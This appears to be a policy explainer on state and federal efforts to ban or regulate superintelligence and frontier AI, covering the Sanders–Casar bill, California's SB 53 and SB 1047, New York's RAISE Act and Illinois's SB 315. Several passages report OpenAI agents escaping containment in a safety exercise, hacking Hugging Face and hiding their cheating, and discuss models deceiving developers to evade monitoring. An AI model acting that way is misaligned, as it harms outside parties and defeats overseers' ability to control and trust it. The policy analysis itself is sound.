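# US States as Possible First Movers on Prohibiting Superintelligence

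## What would it mean for a state to prohibit superintelligence?

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. The word usually means a step beyond artificial general intelligence, a system that equals human reasoning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes both as theoretical. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are trying to build more capable systems, and some of their employees fear that the result could escape human control. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in September 2026 that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

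Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, made the statement in support of a federal bill that would outlaw superintelligence in the United States. Congress has not passed the bill, but states write much of the country's criminal and safety law, and California, New York and Illinois already have laws on advanced AI. A state could try to prohibit superintelligence before any national government does.

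A prohibition, or ban, makes it illegal to develop or deploy a class of system, and no approval can permit it. A pause is a halt that ends when a stated condition is met. The federal bill contains both. It is the most developed attempt so far to put "superintelligence" into a statute, so any state that wanted a ban would probably start from it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. It would also impose a pause on advanced systems below that level until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a review process. Developers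 would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before release. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training). State laws usually set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26, ten times higher.

The permanent ban covers any system that meets either part of a two-part definition. The first part compares the system with people, and the sponsors have worded it in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", along with any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their September 23 release, which survives in full as Orlando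 Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both are the sponsors' descriptions, and a court would apply the bill's own text. The difference still matters, because only the summary's wording includes systems that match human performance without exceeding it.

Suppose a system does as well as a trained professional at programming, mathematics, translation, legal drafting and medical diagnosis, but cannot run a small shop for a month without losing the stock. Under the "match or exceed" wording a prosecutor has a fair case, since five fields are arguably a broad range and the system equals people in each. Under the later wording the case is much weaker, because the system only equals people, and in five fields rather than most. A developer might also train a very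 able model, teach it to refuse certain work, and withhold the software tools that would let it act alone for days. If the statute lacks the words on easy modification, the developer can argue that the model as shipped falls short of the definition. If it includes them, that argument is weak, because the model's full ability is easy to restore. Neither wording specifies which human the system is compared with, and the ban would be quite different depending on whether that is the average adult, a competent professional or the best specialist alive.

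The second part of the definition covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". The sponsors give the overthrow of the federal government as an example. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a report from Turkey's public broadcaster, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, praised this approach because it targets the dangerous kind of development without fixing in advance how such a system would work. This is an advantage because technical thresholds in AI go out of date quickly. But the capability would be hard to prove. Nobody can directly test whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, so officials would have to infer it from smaller tests. The answer also depends partly on things outside the model, such as how well banks, laboratories and power grids defend themselves.

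The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. TRT Haber lists another, the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. An adviser who worked on the draft said the aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human input.

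The list of precursors is where the bill comes closest to covering systems that already exist. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. There is some support for this objection. Sanders and Casar wrote in their September 23 release that AI models can now automate research to build smarter AI, and automating research is on the list. Deception is also on the list, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounted that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment in a safety exercise, hacked the AI firm Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an advocate of business-friendly AI law, argued that some executives could claim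 to have passed the threshold itself already, and that the bill would then amount to a ban on AI.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concluded that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could make a prohibited model legal by altering it. Schlangen's objection therefore probably goes too far for ordinary chatbots, but it is harder to dismiss for the most capable models. Which models the bill would prohibit depends on how strong a capability has to be before it counts, and the sponsors' summaries don't specify a level.

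That uncertainty matters more because the penalties are severe. Sanders and Casar would impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies, which in practice means losing authorization to operate. Tom's Guide reports that companies could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets tied to a violation. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Max called the penalties poorly defined and probably unconstitutional. He speaks for the industry that would face them, but a defendant facing 20 years in prison could argue that the words "most domains" don't make clear where the crime begins.

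Even the word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. On September 22, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If a state banned "superintelligence" without defining it, a court might be unsure whether the law covered a hypothetical machine or the whole AI industry.

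### Measures short of a ban

Most laws and proposals on advanced AI stop well short of prohibition. The mildest are disclosure rules, which require a developer to publish how it tests for serious risks and what it does about them. Incident reporting rules also require it to tell the government when something goes wrong. Outside audits go further by having an independent auditor check whether the company's practices match its promises. Under all of these, the company still decides whether to train a model and when to release it.

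By early December 2026, state law had gone about as far as disclosure, incident reporting and independent oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act centre on the first two, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI policy at the University of Texas School of Law, would put more weight on such oversight. He credited Sanders and Casar with seeing the need for speed, but said their bill overlooked other ways to prevent harm, such as independent verification organizations, which would test AI systems and reveal more about what the leading companies do.

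Emergency shutdown authority, the first measure that takes the decision away from the company, would let state officials order a developer to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat. In California it was still a proposal, dating from November 2026. Officials could use it only after a dangerous model exists and they know about it.

A cap on one kind of research acts earlier. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a federal Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, so it is strictly a pause on one line of work. On November 30, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a looser version. He proposed independent safety tests, a government power to block models that fail them, and a possible waiting period of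 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Rules of that last kind are easy to confuse with a ban, but they let a company release a model, however capable, once officials approve it. A prohibition does not. Amodei rejects prohibition. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that he believed people could build AI safely. Casar replied the same night that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They disagree about whether any test could show that a superintelligent system is safe to run. Slowing down long enough to develop such a test makes sense if one is possible, but otherwise an approval process would only delay an accident.

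### Three designs for a state ban

Congress legislates for the whole country, so Sanders and Casar can propose a ban on developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence in one sentence. A state has to decide which of those acts to prohibit and how far beyond its borders the ban should apply.

(a) A research ban would make it unlawful to develop or train superintelligence inside the state. It suits states where the developers work, above all California. Its weakness is that companies can move the work across state lines. Engineers in San Francisco can write the code and start a training run on computers in another state, so drafters have to specify whether the offence happens where the engineers are or where the chips are. A company could avoid the ban by moving both out of the state.

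(b) A supply ban would make it unlawful to sell or deploy superintelligence to people in the state. Any state can pass one, even a state with no AI laboratory, because every state has customers. But the developer could still build the system elsewhere and use it internally. The Hugging Face attack came out of a safety exercise at the developer, before any customer was involved, so a supply ban in all fifty states would not have applied to it.

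(c) A business-wide ban would forbid any company that does business in the state from developing superintelligence anywhere. The company would have to choose between developing superintelligence and keeping its customers in the state, which is a serious choice if the state is California or New York. This design has the widest reach and is the most open to legal challenge, because one state would be governing conduct in others.

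Officials can enforce a supply ban by examining a finished system, but to enforce a research ban or a business-wide ban they have to judge, before or during training, what a model will be able to do once trained. They could hardly do that without the disclosure duties and outside tests described above, so a state that wants either of these bans needs those weaker measures too.

Some parts of the federal bill have no state equivalent. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls, and the Constitution leaves treaties to the national government. A state's "corporate death penalty" would also be weaker. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so California could usually bar such a company from doing business in the state but could not dissolve it.

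### How a state makes law, and why attention has turned to the states

A bill becomes state law in much the same way as a federal one. The legislature passes it, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote. In about half the states, including California but not New York, voters can also pass laws by ballot initiative, in which a petition with enough signatures puts a proposed law on the ballot. In California, the governor cannot veto a law passed this way, and the legislature cannot change it without voter approval unless the initiative allows that.

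Voters have already used local ballots to restrict data centers. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. He warns against reading much into them, since the complaints were about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure rather than AI research.

A state could base a ban on superintelligence on its general power, often called the police power, to protect the health and safety of its residents. It would not need specific authority to regulate computers, whereas Congress can act only under the powers that the Constitution lists. But the police power alone does not settle whether a state ban would be legal, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the Constitution limits what a state may do to trade and conduct beyond its borders.

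Attention has turned to the states partly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which gives that state's officials power over people and offices that no other state has. The other reason is inaction in Congress. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that Congress had done little to rein in the industry and that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to win over Republicans, who had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections. Landes reported that Democrats won both chambers in those elections. A Democratic Congress could give the bill a hearing, but Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

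Governors have begun to fill the gap. Besides Newsom's order, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI in September, when several possible 2028 presidential candidates were releasing proposals. Neither the order nor the plan went as far as a ban. By early December 2026, no state bill to prohibit superintelligence under any of the three designs had come to public notice. One could still exist, because many legislatures accept bills weeks before their sessions open in January, and a bill with a single sponsor can sit in a state's database for some time before anyone outside the capitol reports it.

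## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

No state bans building superintelligence, but three have laws aimed at the companies most likely to try. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws define which companies and models they cover and designate an office to receive reports, so a state ban could build on them.

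New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's text. Developers usually offer their best models nationwide, so they will have to comply with all three laws. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three states have in effect set a national standard.

### Who the laws cover

The shared definitions come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training on an existing model, so a company can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than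 $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

The revenue test is poorly suited to superintelligence because a startup with $10 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a model far above the computing threshold without having to write a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a short notice when it released the model. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

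The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

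Only that last kind comes close to what people fear from superintelligence, and the definition does not depend on how a model compares with humans. A system could outperform every living mathematician without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, and a much weaker one could pose such a risk by helping someone make a pathogen.

### What companies must publish and report

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its protection of unreleased models against theft, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The legislature left the choice of thresholds and safeguards to each company, which must review its framework at least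 once a year.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report can come out on the same day as the model, so officials may have no time to read it before the release. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions.

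Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, a company can change this schedule by notifying the state in writing. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment that gave the RAISE Act its final form, requires the state office to agree to the change.

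The main differences between the laws are in deadlines, audits, registration and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
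| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Published documents | Framework; report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
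| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
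| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

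Illinois has the strictest of the three laws, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its annual audit requirement as the significant step beyond California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings.

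The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which include following its own framework. If that framework permits training a dangerous model, the company can train one and still pass the audit.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for going to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role isn't covered and has to rely on general whistleblower law. SB 315 also strengthened Illinois's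 general law by amending the state's Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### California's rules for auditors

California has no audit requirement, but on September 9, 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills about the people who would do such audits. One, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations, the outside testers that Kevin Frazier favored over a ban. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for suspending or removing them. A designated organization must show that it can assess an AI system's risks and must be independent of the company it examines, though the company may pay it at market rates.

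AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, claimed in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

In practice, SB 813 is voluntary for AI companies. One clause bars reading the bill to require developers to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. The main incentive to get an audit to a recognized standard is that it counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues the company over harm from an AI system. As late as July 2026, the bill would have set up a stronger institution, an AI standards and safety commission, according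 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

California will soon have officially recognized auditors but no requirement to use them. Illinois will require audits, but it will have no official list of auditors and requires only that an auditor have "demonstrated competence". A California designation would be a natural way to prove that.

### An example: a company announces superintelligence

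Suppose a company announces in December 2026 that it has started training a system meant to exceed humans at most tasks. The company has engineers in San Francisco and New York City and rents the training computers in Texas. Its revenue in 2025 was $2 billion, and it sells an earlier frontier model nationwide.

California law does not require the company to file anything when it announces the project. The company must already have a framework on its website, and if the new project leads it to change that framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. During training, the Office of Emergency Services receives only confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. These would cover the new system once employees begin using it, for example to write code for the next one.

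On January 1, 2027, the company also comes under the laws of New York and Illinois. It has to register in both states because it already sells a frontier model there. In each state it files a disclosure statement listing its business names, main address, local offices, major owners (anyone with 5% or more, if it is privately held) and three contacts. It also pays a share of what the state spends on running the law. The disclosure statement doesn't have to describe the new system, how capable it might be, or where it is being trained.

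A company must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a system. The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that built a superintelligence and used it only internally would never have to publish that report. The states would learn of the system only through the confidential summaries, or through an incident report if something went badly wrong.

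From January 1, 2028, Illinois would require the annual audit. By then the company would have been training for a year.

### Could an official stop the training?

None of the three laws lets an official refuse permission for a training run or order a company to halt one, though a few clauses come close.

Of the requirements in these laws, the registration rule in New York and Illinois is worded most like a ban. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But a company can comply by filing the statement and paying its share of costs, and neither legislature gave officials any ground for rejecting an accurate and complete statement. The New York office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for much more detail, but reading that as a power to approve or refuse registration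 would be a stretch. The penalty for not registering is also small, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid share of costs. The attorney general might also seek the larger penalty for failing to submit a required document.

A company's duty to follow its own framework has more force. Suppose a company promises in its framework to stop training if tests show that the model can automate AI research. If it continues training after such a result, it breaks the law in California and New York, and from 2028 in Illinois. But the company can change the framework without anyone's consent, and it has 30 days to publish a change, so it can drop the promise first and explain later. In the meantime, the ban on false or misleading statements would stop it from claiming that the promise still held. The remaining check is mostly publicity, since customers, employees and legislators would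 see that the company had withdrawn a safety commitment.

In California, a company that broke the promise would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of the revenue of the company in this example. The attorney general could argue that each day of training was a separate violation, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations.

SB 53 lets courts issue injunctions only over retaliation against whistleblowers. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A safety employee whom the company has punished for speaking up can ask a judge for a quick order, which stays in force while the company appeals. The order can protect the employee's position but can't restrict the training run the employee complained about.

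General state law may offer another route to a court-ordered halt. All three acts preserve remedies available under other state laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and New York's Executive Law gives a similar power against repeated or persistent illegality in business. An attorney general could use these laws to seek an order making a company follow its framework. If the company had promised in that framework to stop training, the order would amount to a halt. But a court would first have to accept that these general laws can add an injunction to an AI statute whose own remedy is a fine, and the company could try to escape the order by amending its framework. This looks like the strongest argument available under existing law, but it would reach only a company that had promised to stop.

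SB 53 does not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, so even a company that wanted to shut one down might not be able to do so quickly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis, explained that the bill lacked this requirement. The emergency shutdown authority proposed in California in November 2026 would provide the power to order a shutdown, which is currently missing.

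California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. San Francisco and Chicago therefore can't pass their own bans on superintelligence unless their state legislatures change these laws. The laws don't block local votes on data centers, because they don't take over land use or electricity regulation.

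### The record since January 2026

Only California's SB 53 has been in force long enough to have a record, and much of that record is not public. Companies' frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first report on incidents, with the details combined and anonymized, from January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 1, 2029. Until these reports come out, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports each state has received, if any.

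Enforcement is also hard to follow. California's attorney general has to file a civil suit to collect a penalty, and a suit is normally public, but an investigation that ends in a quiet correction is not. It is unclear whether the attorney general has opened any case under the act. California's design may slow enforcement as well, because companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on to the attorney general. In Illinois, companies send them directly to the attorney general.

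The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July shows why critics say the reporting triggers are too high. The laws recognize four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack fits three of them poorly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but on the natural reading only if the damage reaches the law's threshold, so an AI system could cause $900 million in damage to another company without meeting this test.

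The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents did try to hide their cheating, but deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. I think the better reading is that both conditions were met, because an exercise designed to test something else, such as hacking skill, was not designed to elicit deception, and a successful attack on an outside company does show an increased risk. But OpenAI could argue that everything happened inside an evaluation, and a company with 15 days to decide and lawyers to advise it could reasonably reach that conclusion.

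The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made the question easier, because a loss of control that damaged someone's finances or property would have been enough.

New York and Illinois adopted California's four categories of critical safety incidents unchanged. Their 72-hour deadline will bring reports in sooner, but it doesn't expand which incidents must be reported. The New York office could add reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. That review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so lowering the reporting threshold in California would take new legislation.

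Supporters can answer that these laws were never meant to do more. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey argued that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep technical standards out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave officials unable to act on what they learn, since a law can let them halt a dangerous model without specifying in advance how the model works.

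## How did SB 1047 fail and SB 53 and the RAISE Act pass?

The legislatures of California and New York have both passed bills that would have barred companies from releasing some AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to replace it with a weaker version. These two episodes are the best available evidence of how strict an AI law a state can enact.

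### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. The version that reached Newsom (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It had no revenue test, so a startup with little revenue that trained such a model would have had the same duties as Google.

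Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run, the model, and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. The developer also had to write and publish a safety protocol, including the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Companies running large computing clusters needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

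Once the model existed, the developer could not release it, or use it for anything except training, testing or legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes committed by a model with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. SB 1047 would therefore have covered a company that built a superintelligence and kept it for its own use, whereas SB 53 requires little more than confidential summaries from such a company.

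SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The company decided when to use its own shutdown switch, and the attorney general needed a judge to issue an injunction. Fines for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model covered. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026 and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing thresholds.

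SB 1047 would not have banned superintelligence in the way the Sanders–Casar bill would, because its rules did not depend on how a system compared with people. A developer could have released a system far more capable than any human if it could show that its safeguards made the risk reasonable. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of its competitors. A company with the best protocol in the industry would have had a good defense, even if the whole industry's protocols were poor.

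### Who supported it and who fought it

The California Senate voted 32–1 for SB 1047 in May 2024, according to California Compute's *SB 1047 veto*, a page on a site about the state's AI policy. That was before the summer's amendments and most of the lobbying. In its 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption from some of the duties, adding outside audits and placing the planned regulator under a board. The Assembly passed the final version on August 28 and the Senate agreed to it the next day.

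According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's support was qualified, but it meant that the leading developers were divided.

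OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Google and Meta also opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The state's chamber of commerce argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position as the global center of the AI industry at risk (CalChamber, 2024).

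The critics' objection to the release bar had merit, because a developer would have had to predict before launch what a judge would later consider an unreasonable risk from a new kind of product. But courts have long applied the unreasonable risk standard to dangerous products, and manufacturers of cars and medical devices manage to work under it. The standard is harder to apply to AI because there is little past experience from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

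### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the public might get a "false sense of security". He also thought the bill gave too little weight to how people use AI. It would have applied strict standards to a large system doing basic tasks, whether or not the setting was high-risk or involved critical decisions or sensitive data.

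He did not cite the shutdown requirement or the release bar as reasons for the veto. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence and science. A governor defending a state ban could quote that sentence.

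Newsom's objection about size doesn't explain much about his veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for large companies. His position can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a crude threshold matters less when a law only requires documents, since wrongly including a harmless model then puts little burden on its developer. But that defense means his real concern was how heavy the duties were.

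His objection about use matters more for superintelligence. People who want a ban believe the danger lies in what the system can do, whether its owner uses it for drug discovery or for answering email. A governor who thinks the law should depend on how a system is used will consider any ban defined by capability badly designed.

Newsom also noted in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their importance to the state was clearly on his mind, though he did not claim that they would leave if he signed the bill.

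Economic Security California Action, one of SB 1047's sponsors, called the veto a lost opportunity. Its press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), presented the bill as popular with voters. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers on technology, expected legislators elsewhere to copy the bill or do something similar in their next sessions, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. New York's legislators did so with the RAISE Act.

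### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly criticized SB 1047 in August 2024, before Newsom chose her.

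The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It found that AI companies had not settled on common norms for disclosure and that important areas of their work remained opaque. To fix this, it favored independent evaluations, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and requirements to publish information about models.

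Few controlled studies of AI policy exist, so the group interpreted evidence broadly, drawing on modeling, simulation, and the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy. They wrote that policymakers should consider predicted harms as well as harms that have already happened, and that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible. This reasoning counters the argument that a state has no evidence for a ban until a disaster happens.

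None of their eight principles recommends a shutdown requirement or a bar on releasing dangerous models. But they did not reject either measure, and they declined to argue for or against any particular bill. They also expected officials to learn from incident reports where existing powers fell short and new authority might be necessary.

### How SB 53 became law

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a much smaller bill, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37–0 before it contained the provisions that made it important. Wiener added those rules, on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting, in July, after the working group had finished.

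A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that was narrower than SB 1047. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had already approved the bill 12–0. The youth-led advocacy group Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and Common Sense Media supported it. The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, while CalChamber and a coalition of trade associations opposed it unless it was amended.

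Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European rules. The final act has a narrow version of this idea, under which a company can meet the incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated.

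The bill lost several provisions between July and September:

- The committee proposed annual outside audits from 2030, and the final act has none.
- It also wanted companies to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. This was only a duty to disclose, but it is missing from the list of topics that a company's published framework must cover.
- The July text required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Under the final act they send confidential summaries to the state.
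- The committee's revenue threshold was $100 million, and the final one is $500 million.

One revision strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk. The July definition required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in a later analysis that the number had fallen to 50. But the same revision tightened the conditions on how the harm must come about.

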